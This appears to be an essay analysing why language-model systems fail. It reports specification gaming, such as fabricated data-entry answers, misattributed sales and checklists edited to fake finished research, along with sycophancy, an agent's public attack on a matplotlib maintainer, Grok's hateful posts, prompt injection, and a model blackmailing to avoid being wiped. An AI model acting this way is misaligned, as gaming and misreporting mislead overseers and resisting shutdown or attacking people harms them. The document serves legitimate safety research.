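Some models understand what the user wants well enough but still do something else that satisfies the stated task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that allow this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking.

In the study's data-entry setting, the model receives several files that should each contain a task, but one is empty. The prompt tells the model that a program will check for an answer to every task and for the right basic format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales assistant can't reach its quota with valid sales but can reach it by recording a colleague's sale as its own. A customer-service assistant can raise its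 ratings by offering the feedback link mainly to customers who seem pleased. Every frontier model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often.

Earlier experiments had found similar behaviour in board games. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, which showed it in a simple chess setting. In Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025), which used tic-tac-toe, OpenAI's o3-mini planned to rewrite the board so that it already had two marks in a row and then complete the line. Another strategy was to change the rules so that a full board counted as a win. The examples of board rewriting come from conditions labelled "creative" and "evil", so they are weak evidence of what models do with ordinary instructions.

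Changing the prompt directly tests whether it is the root cause, because the weights stay the same. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. The original prompt had not covered impossible tasks, and adding one sentence removed most of the harm. An explicit ban on recording invalid sales nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting.

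Bans had less effect in the programming settings, where one of the tests that the code had to pass was wrong and models often wrote code to satisfy it anyway. Telling them not to tailor code to the tests reduced this only modestly, which suggests that the prompt's wording was not the whole cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues attribute much of the behaviour to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which would make the training reward a better candidate for the objective than the prompt. They also point out that their bans named the exact exploit, but an operator won't know every exploit in advance.

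### Reward hacking within one conversation

Prompting most resembles training when a model receives a score, revises its work and receives another score. This loop can produce in-context reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality of the work stays the same or falls. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and each new attempt depends on the earlier attempts and feedback accumulated in the conversation.

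Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this with 23 personal essays written for college admission. One copy of a language model, the judge, graded an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy of the same model, the author, rewrote the essay using the feedback. The loop ran for five rounds. Human annotators then graded the original and rewritten essays with the same rubric. Three annotators graded each essay, and none of them saw two versions of the same one.

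The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' and stayed there, while the annotators' scores dropped in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the annotators saw no lasting improvement in depth, detail or style after the first rewrite, and sometimes saw a decline.

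Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to grade each essay in a fresh conversation, and those scores stayed close to the annotators'. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. They also suggest that the pair drifts towards essays that the model misjudges even without that history, but this fits the fresh-conversation result less well, since the same model judged those essays accurately when it saw them alone.

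By the root test, this could be costly evaluation or a wrong objective. If people had graded every round, there could have been no gap, which suggests costly evaluation. If the judge's score is the objective, a perfect author would exploit the same errors, so the objective is wrong. The mess under the rug is ambiguous in the same way, but the robot's measure, visible dirt, is flawed from the start and doesn't change. The judge graded fairly accurately at first, but less so as the conversation grew. An engineer might fix this by starting a new conversation for each grading, without changing the rubric or the model.

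Side effects can appear in such loops too. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan and colleagues studied a model that repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, with simulated people standing in for readers. They report that the tweets became more toxic. Like the vase, toxicity matters to people but lies outside the stated goal.

A loop can also uncover cheating that a model almost never tries at first. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a task where they could score well only by editing a checklist to make a user think unfinished research was complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed the model its low score, asked it to reflect and let it try again in the same conversation, it cheated in 2% of runs. For the other three models, the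 rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

These figures count a run as cheating if the model cheated successfully on any attempt, and the task offered no honest way to get a high score, so they don't measure how often a model would cheat on ordinary work. They do show that how a model behaves on its first attempt can be a poor guide to how it behaves after several rounds of feedback. But reflection alone never led a model to edit its own reward function, the most extreme cheat that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested.

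The essay and checklist experiments appear to conflict on whether better models make the problem worse. GPT-4 showed less reward hacking than GPT-3.5 on the essays, whereas more capable models found the checklist cheat faster and more often. This is probably because the two tasks fail for different reasons. A better model makes fewer of the judging mistakes that cause the essay loop to fail, but it is also better at discovering the kind of cheat that causes the checklist loop to fail.

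### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, instructions contributed to a public accident involving Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases users had not prompted it to do so.

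xAI blamed an update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update remained in place for 16 hours. The company says that it ran experiments, including ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human" and to keep the reply engaging.

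According to xAI's statement, quoted by Engadget, these lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its "core values" to be engaging. The line about tone also made it repeat the attitudes of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

Of the four faults, this is closest to asking for the wrong thing. A model that understood the tone of a hateful post perfectly and reflected it as instructed would write a hateful reply. Improving the model's reading would make it do this more reliably, just as the robot gets better at pouring away bleach as it learns. One could also call the fault an omission, since most people would take an exception for hateful posts for granted and the line didn't include one. Grok's other instructions or its training should have supplied that exception, but according to xAI they sometimes failed to.

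It is less clear whether the instructions were the whole cause. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This change was separate from the lines the company later blamed.

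Both explanations may be partly right. The three lines may have been necessary for the posts, as xAI's experiments suggest, while the model's training may have determined what behaviour "not afraid to offend" produced. Giving the same lines to models trained on different text would help show how much each contributed. Grok's behaviour after the repair is weaker evidence, because xAI removed the old instructions and refactored the whole system at the same time.

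### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then posted a link to a blog entry it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

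The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that the operator left the agent running for another six days without explaining why.

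The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which the agent was supposed to read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back when right, call things out and champion free speech. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent was instructed not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

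An ordinary reading of that rule would have forbidden the post. The agent's stated goal of getting bug fixes into scientific software doesn't explain it either, since publicly attacking a maintainer is a poor way to get the next fix accepted. The post makes more sense as something a proud, combative programmer might write after a rejection. Shambaugh thinks the file primed the agent for this, and he stresses how tame the file is compared with the elaborate prompts people normally use to get around a model's safety training. His explanation is plausible, but it is untested because nobody has reported running the same agent with individual lines of the file removed.

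The file may have had more than one author. It included the words "yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. If the agent wrote those lines, no designer chose them, but the root test for a wrong objective assumes that a designer specified $J$. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, which makes it harder to trace the post to any one model's training.

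It is uncertain whether this was an accident. The Shamblog estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The last two cases would be misuse.

### Misreading an instruction

The instructions given to Grok and the matplotlib agent looked questionable. Programming experiments can show what happens when the instruction is sound and the model moves away from it. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models correct problem statements but swapped the expected outputs of two tests, making both tests wrong. The model wrote a program, saw one test it had failed, and revised the program, repeating this for up to eight turns.

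All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than on their first attempt. Claude got worse with each turn, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. The researchers sorted the bad revisions into types, mostly using GPT-5. For most models, 40–70% of these revisions showed "semantic drifting", where the new program broke the original specification or solved a different problem. The models often inferred from the wrong test that they had misunderstood the problem, when they had understood it correctly.

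If the objective is the problem statement, then the objective was correct. A system with perfect beliefs would have known that the test was mistaken and kept its program, which points to faulty learning. The results of further training support this diagnosis. When the researchers added examples of misleading test results to the training data, one small model's bad revisions fell from 855 to 85, even though the instructions at test time had not changed. The extra training also made that model slower to accept feedback, and it did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests.

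### Obeying text that was not an instruction

The models should have weighed the wrong test results as information, but instead followed them over the problem statement. Language models more generally have difficulty telling information from instructions. The web pages, emails and files an agent reads during a task may contain sentences that look like instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker puts such sentences there deliberately.

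The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this weakness is built into the technology. In SQL injection, an attacker disguises database commands as ordinary data, and programmers can block the attack by keeping the two apart. A language model receives instructions and data together as text and predicts what comes next. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's view that there is "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'", and that complete protection may therefore never be possible.

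To defend against prompt injection, a system has to classify which parts of its input carry authority, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark some text as data, or try to detect attacks. The NCSC describes these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that others can trick into using its powers for their benefit.

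Amodei and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their scheme, but the same confusion can cause harm without an attacker. If a model knew who had written each sentence and what authority that person had, it would not obey a stray line in an email. Under the root test, the cause is therefore faulty learning. The 2016 description of faulty learning includes models too simple to represent what they need to, which is close to the NCSC's complaint. If the agency is right, more training data would reduce the errors but not eliminate them.

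Grok's case is slightly different because Grok didn't need to mistake the hateful posts in a thread for instructions to be influenced by them. A genuine instruction, the line about matching tone, made its replies depend on those posts. A classifier that perfectly separated instructions from other text would not have prevented this, but a better instruction might have.

### A goal and a character

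A prompt can be a wrong objective in much the same way as a reward can. The sales quota and the line about tone each set a target that a system could meet by doing harm, and rewording them can remove the incentive. A prompt is also easier to correct than a reward, since an operator can edit it without retraining the model.

But a prompt can also describe who is supposed to be doing the work, which no reward function in the 2016 scheme does. A reward ranks outcomes, and the cleaning robot has the same character, if it has one, whether its reward favours clean floors or bleach. Calling an agent a "scientific programming God" gives it a character without ranking any outcomes, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people who talk and act like that. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed also describe a speaker, one who isn't afraid to offend and who replies like a human.

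A defender of the original scheme could answer that a character is only shorthand for a set of goals. On this view, a programming god wants recognition and dislikes being turned down, so the file indirectly specified a bad objective, and an operator could get the same behaviour by replacing the description with an explicit list of those goals. That is testable in principle, but the list would have to include everything the model associates with the character, most of which the operator never wrote and may not be able to predict. The same description could also bring out different behaviour in a model trained on different text. Editing the description might have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, so the root test points to the prompt, but this doesn't show that the prompt caused the harm by acting as an objective.

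## What does costly evaluation mean for a language model?

An operator can edit a bad prompt, but training has already set many of the model's habits, and much of that training depends on somebody judging the model's answers. Nobody can judge all of them carefully, so Amodei and colleagues' root cause of costly evaluation applies. For a chatbot, full evaluation would mean having a competent person check every answer. Feedback training replaces most of that checking with a learned score.

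### From pairs of answers to a score

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. The plot has a hole that only a careful reader would find. The developer wants an editor to judge the chatbot's answer, but training needs far more judgments than editors can give. Instead, raters spend a minute judging which of two answers is better, one that praises the story or one that points out the hole.

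A reward model turns many such choices into a score $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean that raters choose each answer half the time, and a difference of 1 means they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

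Now suppose raters prefer the praise in 55% of comparisons. The praise then scores higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. A chatbot that copied the raters would praise the story 55% of the time, but feedback training maximises the score, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the earlier model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

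so training multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If the earlier model gave each answer half the time, the results are as follows.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of answers that praise the story |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

A slight preference among the raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The result also depends on the starting point, since a model that initially praised such stories 1% of the time would rise to only 7% at $\beta = 0.1$.

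Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. To test real reward models for such a bias, they wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt they sampled 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others.

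Better ratings would help with the short story, but more ratings of the same kind would only measure the 0.20 more precisely. If editors with an hour to spare preferred the honest answer 55% of the time, the same training at $\beta = 0.1$ would reduce the praise to 12%. The root cause is therefore costly evaluation if the objective is the editor's verdict, and a wrong objective if it is the rater's quick choice. The robot's mess under the rug had the same ambiguity. Costly evaluation seems the more natural description here, because the developer would have used editors if it could have afforded them.

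But an hour of reading helps only raters who missed something. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they share the user's mistake or because they prefer a reply that feels supportive. Better information would correct the mistake, but a rater who thinks a nervous writer needs encouragement may still choose the praise after finding the flaw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

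On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

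The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The company combines several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, safe and helpful and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

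Before the release, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

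By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up button is an easily collected signal of the kind Amodei and colleagues describe. It records how a user feels about an answer at the time, but the harm may appear weeks later. OpenAI plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which assumes that users would have judged the answers differently given more time. This evidence supports the view that costly evaluation is the root of the problem.

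But cost doesn't explain the whole episode. A few testers had formed a better judgement before the release, but OpenAI gave it less weight than the user trial. OpenAI also chose how to combine the reward signals. If that combination favoured flattery, even a perfect learner would have flattered users, so the objective would have been wrong. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is hard to say how much that signal contributed.

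### How much models flatter, and where it comes from

Asking more users would probably not have exposed the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. User ratings are an especially poor substitute for careful evaluation here because the answer can distort the rater's judgement.

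Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder. On Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

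*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Because agreement is often appropriate, the study counted it as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, which suggests that developers can nearly eliminate the problem on such tests. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by about 7 percentage points on average, even though the weights stayed the same.

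These figures depend on how researchers run the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured sycophancy. It also warns that researchers often score replies with an automated judge without checking it against human judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check theirs, and it agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

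The same team examined three collections of human comparisons for a bias like the one in the short-story example. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The example's 55–45 split is a ten-point difference, so its bias is about as large as in the first two collections. In the real data, though, much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

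Preference training may also not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models, including Olmo 3, at successive stages of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions trained only on text and example dialogues scored at least 92% as high as the versions that also had preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

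This is good evidence that raters are not to blame for everything, at least in small models. But larger, preference-trained models wrote a sizable part of the example dialogues, so raters' preferences may have entered the small models that way. Yang and colleagues could not check whether this happened.

Their result also shows a weakness in the test for costly evaluation. If experts judged every answer during feedback training and the developer optimised hard for their verdicts, the training could remove flattery that the model had picked up from example dialogues, before any rater was involved. Careful judging would then fix the failure even though a lack of it did not originally cause the failure.

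### A document in place of an objective

Costly evaluation hardly applies to pretraining, because the loss is easy to compute and nobody evaluates the model's conduct. Developers who filter the corpus judge other people's writing, not what the model does for a user. Costly evaluation requires at least a few samples of the true objective, and pretraining provides none.

Post-training does provide judgements, but what they measure is less clear. OpenAI's Model Spec, like Anthropic's constitution, describes in ordinary language how the company's models should behave. It discourages sycophancy, yet the sycophantic April update passed the company's review. OpenAI says the experts who try out each model have internalised the Model Spec, and that their work also involves "judgment and taste". In its first account of the update, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's default personality as "useful, supportive,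 and respectful of different values and experience", and admits that each quality can have unintended side effects. This list of qualities doesn't determine how supportive an answer should be when the user is wrong.

To turn such qualities into scores, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for 20 values. The instructions for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that applied these instructions, and in separate runs they used instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with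 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites.

The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave mixed results. But the AI judge scored every answer in training, so a shortage of evaluations can't explain the difference. The instructions defined "supportive" in a way few developers would accept, and using them more often would only have reinforced that definition.

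Defenders of the 2016 scheme can reply that the instructions were an easy substitute for human judgement. Amodei and colleagues never required a formula for the objective. They thought consulting a person about a given situation would be enough, and the person whose office is cleaned has no written definition of a clean room either. On this view, the constitution or Model Spec guides the people who judge, and their verdict on each case is the objective.

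This works well when judges would agree. Cheng and colleagues gave models statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. When the models clearly took a position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. Almost any careful judge would mark those endorsements as failures without interpreting a specification.

Judges also disagree. When users made moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues classed as invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a collection made in five countries to study diverse values, leaned the other way by 2.3 points. A developer can therefore get opposite training signals depending on whom it asks and how. But the two groups saw different examples and had different instructions,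 so this doesn't show that careful judges would disagree about the same answer. In the short-story example, the choice between raters and editors moved the share of praise from 88% to 12%.

More time would reduce disagreement that comes from haste, but disagreement about how much candour a distressed person needs may remain however much time is allowed. The office robot has one user to satisfy, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose among several default personalities. A developer can also recover an objective by selecting a panel of judges and averaging their verdicts. But selecting the panel is then part of designing the objective, and people who would have selected a different panel can reasonably say that the objective is wrong.

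### If every output could be judged well

The test for costly evaluation is to imagine that a developer could afford a careful judgement of every output, and it is more useful if the judging takes place only during training. If judges also checked each answer before it reached anyone, they could stop almost any failure they agreed about, including Grok's antisemitic posts and the attack on Shambaugh. Nearly every accident would then count as costly evaluation, whatever had caused it.

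Careful judging in training should remove most failures that depend on fooling or pleasing a hurried judge. These include flattery, when judges agree that it is flattery, and the code changes that Claude hid from an automated grader. Judges who gave credit for honest uncertainty would also remove the incentive to guess that right-or-wrong grading creates.

Failures would remain where careful judges still disagreed, because no verdict would count as correct. They would also remain in situations that never came up in training. For example, xAI's instructions to Grok to match the tone of a thread took effect after training, and perfect judgements of its replies to other instructions might not have prepared it for them. The same applies to a stray command in an unfamiliar kind of file, and to any gap in safety training where a model falls back on its pretraining prior. A developer could try to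 produce and judge answers to those prompts too. But the judges would already be perfect, so the problem would be too narrow a range of training cases, which suggests faulty learning.

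## Does poor training data already cover failures that come from pretraining?

Amodei and colleagues' third root of accidents, faulty learning, already covers failures that come from training data. It includes both "insufficient or poorly curated training data" and distribution shift. Some language models behave well in the situations their developers prepared them for but revert to patterns from internet text in others. If faulty learning explains this, pretraining does not need a separate root.

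Blackmail is a good case for testing the idea, because Anthropic has published both the failure and a series of experiments on its cause.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic released a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts on its own motive against the instructions of the people it works for. The researchers put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

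In one scenario, the model reads and answers a company's email, and its stated goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that new leaders plan to wipe it, that a man called Kyle has the authority to do so, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later account of the cause, quotes the reasoning of a model that chose the threat. The model acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because being wiped would end its ability to serve its goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, warns that such written reasoning may not reveal what really drove an action.

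If we take the model's reasoning at face value, the test of perfect beliefs doesn't point to faulty learning. Better information would stop the robot with the wet mop, but the model's reasoning already included the affair and the wipe, and it correctly named what the model was about to do. Lynch and colleagues similarly write that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

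Later Claude models scored near zero on the blackmail test because Anthropic had changed their training, so the failure could disappear without a better prompt. This counts against blaming the prompt, though its objective could still be considered wrong, like the reward that left out the vase, because an agent that cared only about serving American interests would have a reason to avoid being wiped.

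### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, which would be a wrong objective. Other training, such as training meant to make the model more capable, might have taught it something that carried over badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model never learned how to behave in such situations and reverted to its pretraining prior.

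Kutasov and colleagues now think gaps in the safety training data were largely responsible for the blackmail. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats that didn't show an agent using tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in the blackmail scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It most likely got those expectations from science fiction.

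To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate was still high for Claude. This suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour to one character, and that a different name weakened that link. The result doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because a habit learned from rewards for completing tasks might also have come out more strongly under an unfamiliar name.

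A second argument comes from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues used it to further train four versions of a smaller model, and behaviour improved even in the version that had received no special preparation. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, behaviour should have got worse. The improvement is evidence against the first explanation, but weaker evidence against the second, because the researchers used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the second explanation attributes the problem to other kinds of tasks.

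Their remaining evidence is that better data reduced the problem. This alone doesn't identify the cause either, just as careful judges could train away flattery that came from somewhere else. But the details of which data worked are informative.

### Refusals, reasons and stories

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in three tests of misbehaviour (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). They used Claude to generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

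They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the system prompt. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, and work transparently within society's rules. The researchers deleted these instructions before training and trained the model only on the replies. In these replies, the assistant still turned down the unethical option but was more likely to reason about its ethics and values. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

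Another set of examples did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data, although it looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

The researchers also tried to change the pretraining prior. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. After a small amount of generic chat training, the model committed blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. These percentages aren't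 comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because that figure is an average over three tests of a model that had already been through Anthropic's full training.

The stories narrated the AI's decision-making as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues gave many of the characters good "mental health", such as the ability to set boundaries and stay calm. They don't know whether this mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

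All of this evidence comes from a developer studying its own models in fictional scenarios, and most of it from small and medium-sized models. The tests can also overstate the improvement. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. Lynch and colleagues also report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

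### Text about good and bad AIs

Anthropic changed the prior of a model already pretrained on internet text. A more direct test would vary the pretraining data itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies learned in pretraining.

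The researchers trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage. One version used ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and plot summaries. In one version these documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they showed AIs behaving well.

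The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 "article" questions. Another 1,503 "textbook" questions had no matching documents, so they test whether any effect extends to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives results after all the models had the same post-training on example dialogues and preferences, with no system prompt.

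| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and mostly survived post-training. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse is less clear. With two options, a model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect guessing by small models. The extra text about badly behaved AIs made no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on that text throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest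 that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

This result changed when the researchers added the bad text only in a short stage at the end of base-model training. That model chose the bad action 74% of the time before post-training and 46% afterwards. Text about AIs can therefore push a model towards bad behaviour, but the effect depends on the amount and order of the training in ways nobody can yet predict.

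The results for stories also conflict with Anthropic's. Tice and colleagues tried fiction about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and found it worked much less well than their documents. They offer several explanations. Many of the words in fiction go to plot and scenery, small models may fail to carry a lesson from low-stakes stories into high-stakes choices, and the successful documents closely resembled the test questions. The last explanation would make the fall to 9% less impressive, but it doesn't easily explain the similar fall on the textbook questions.

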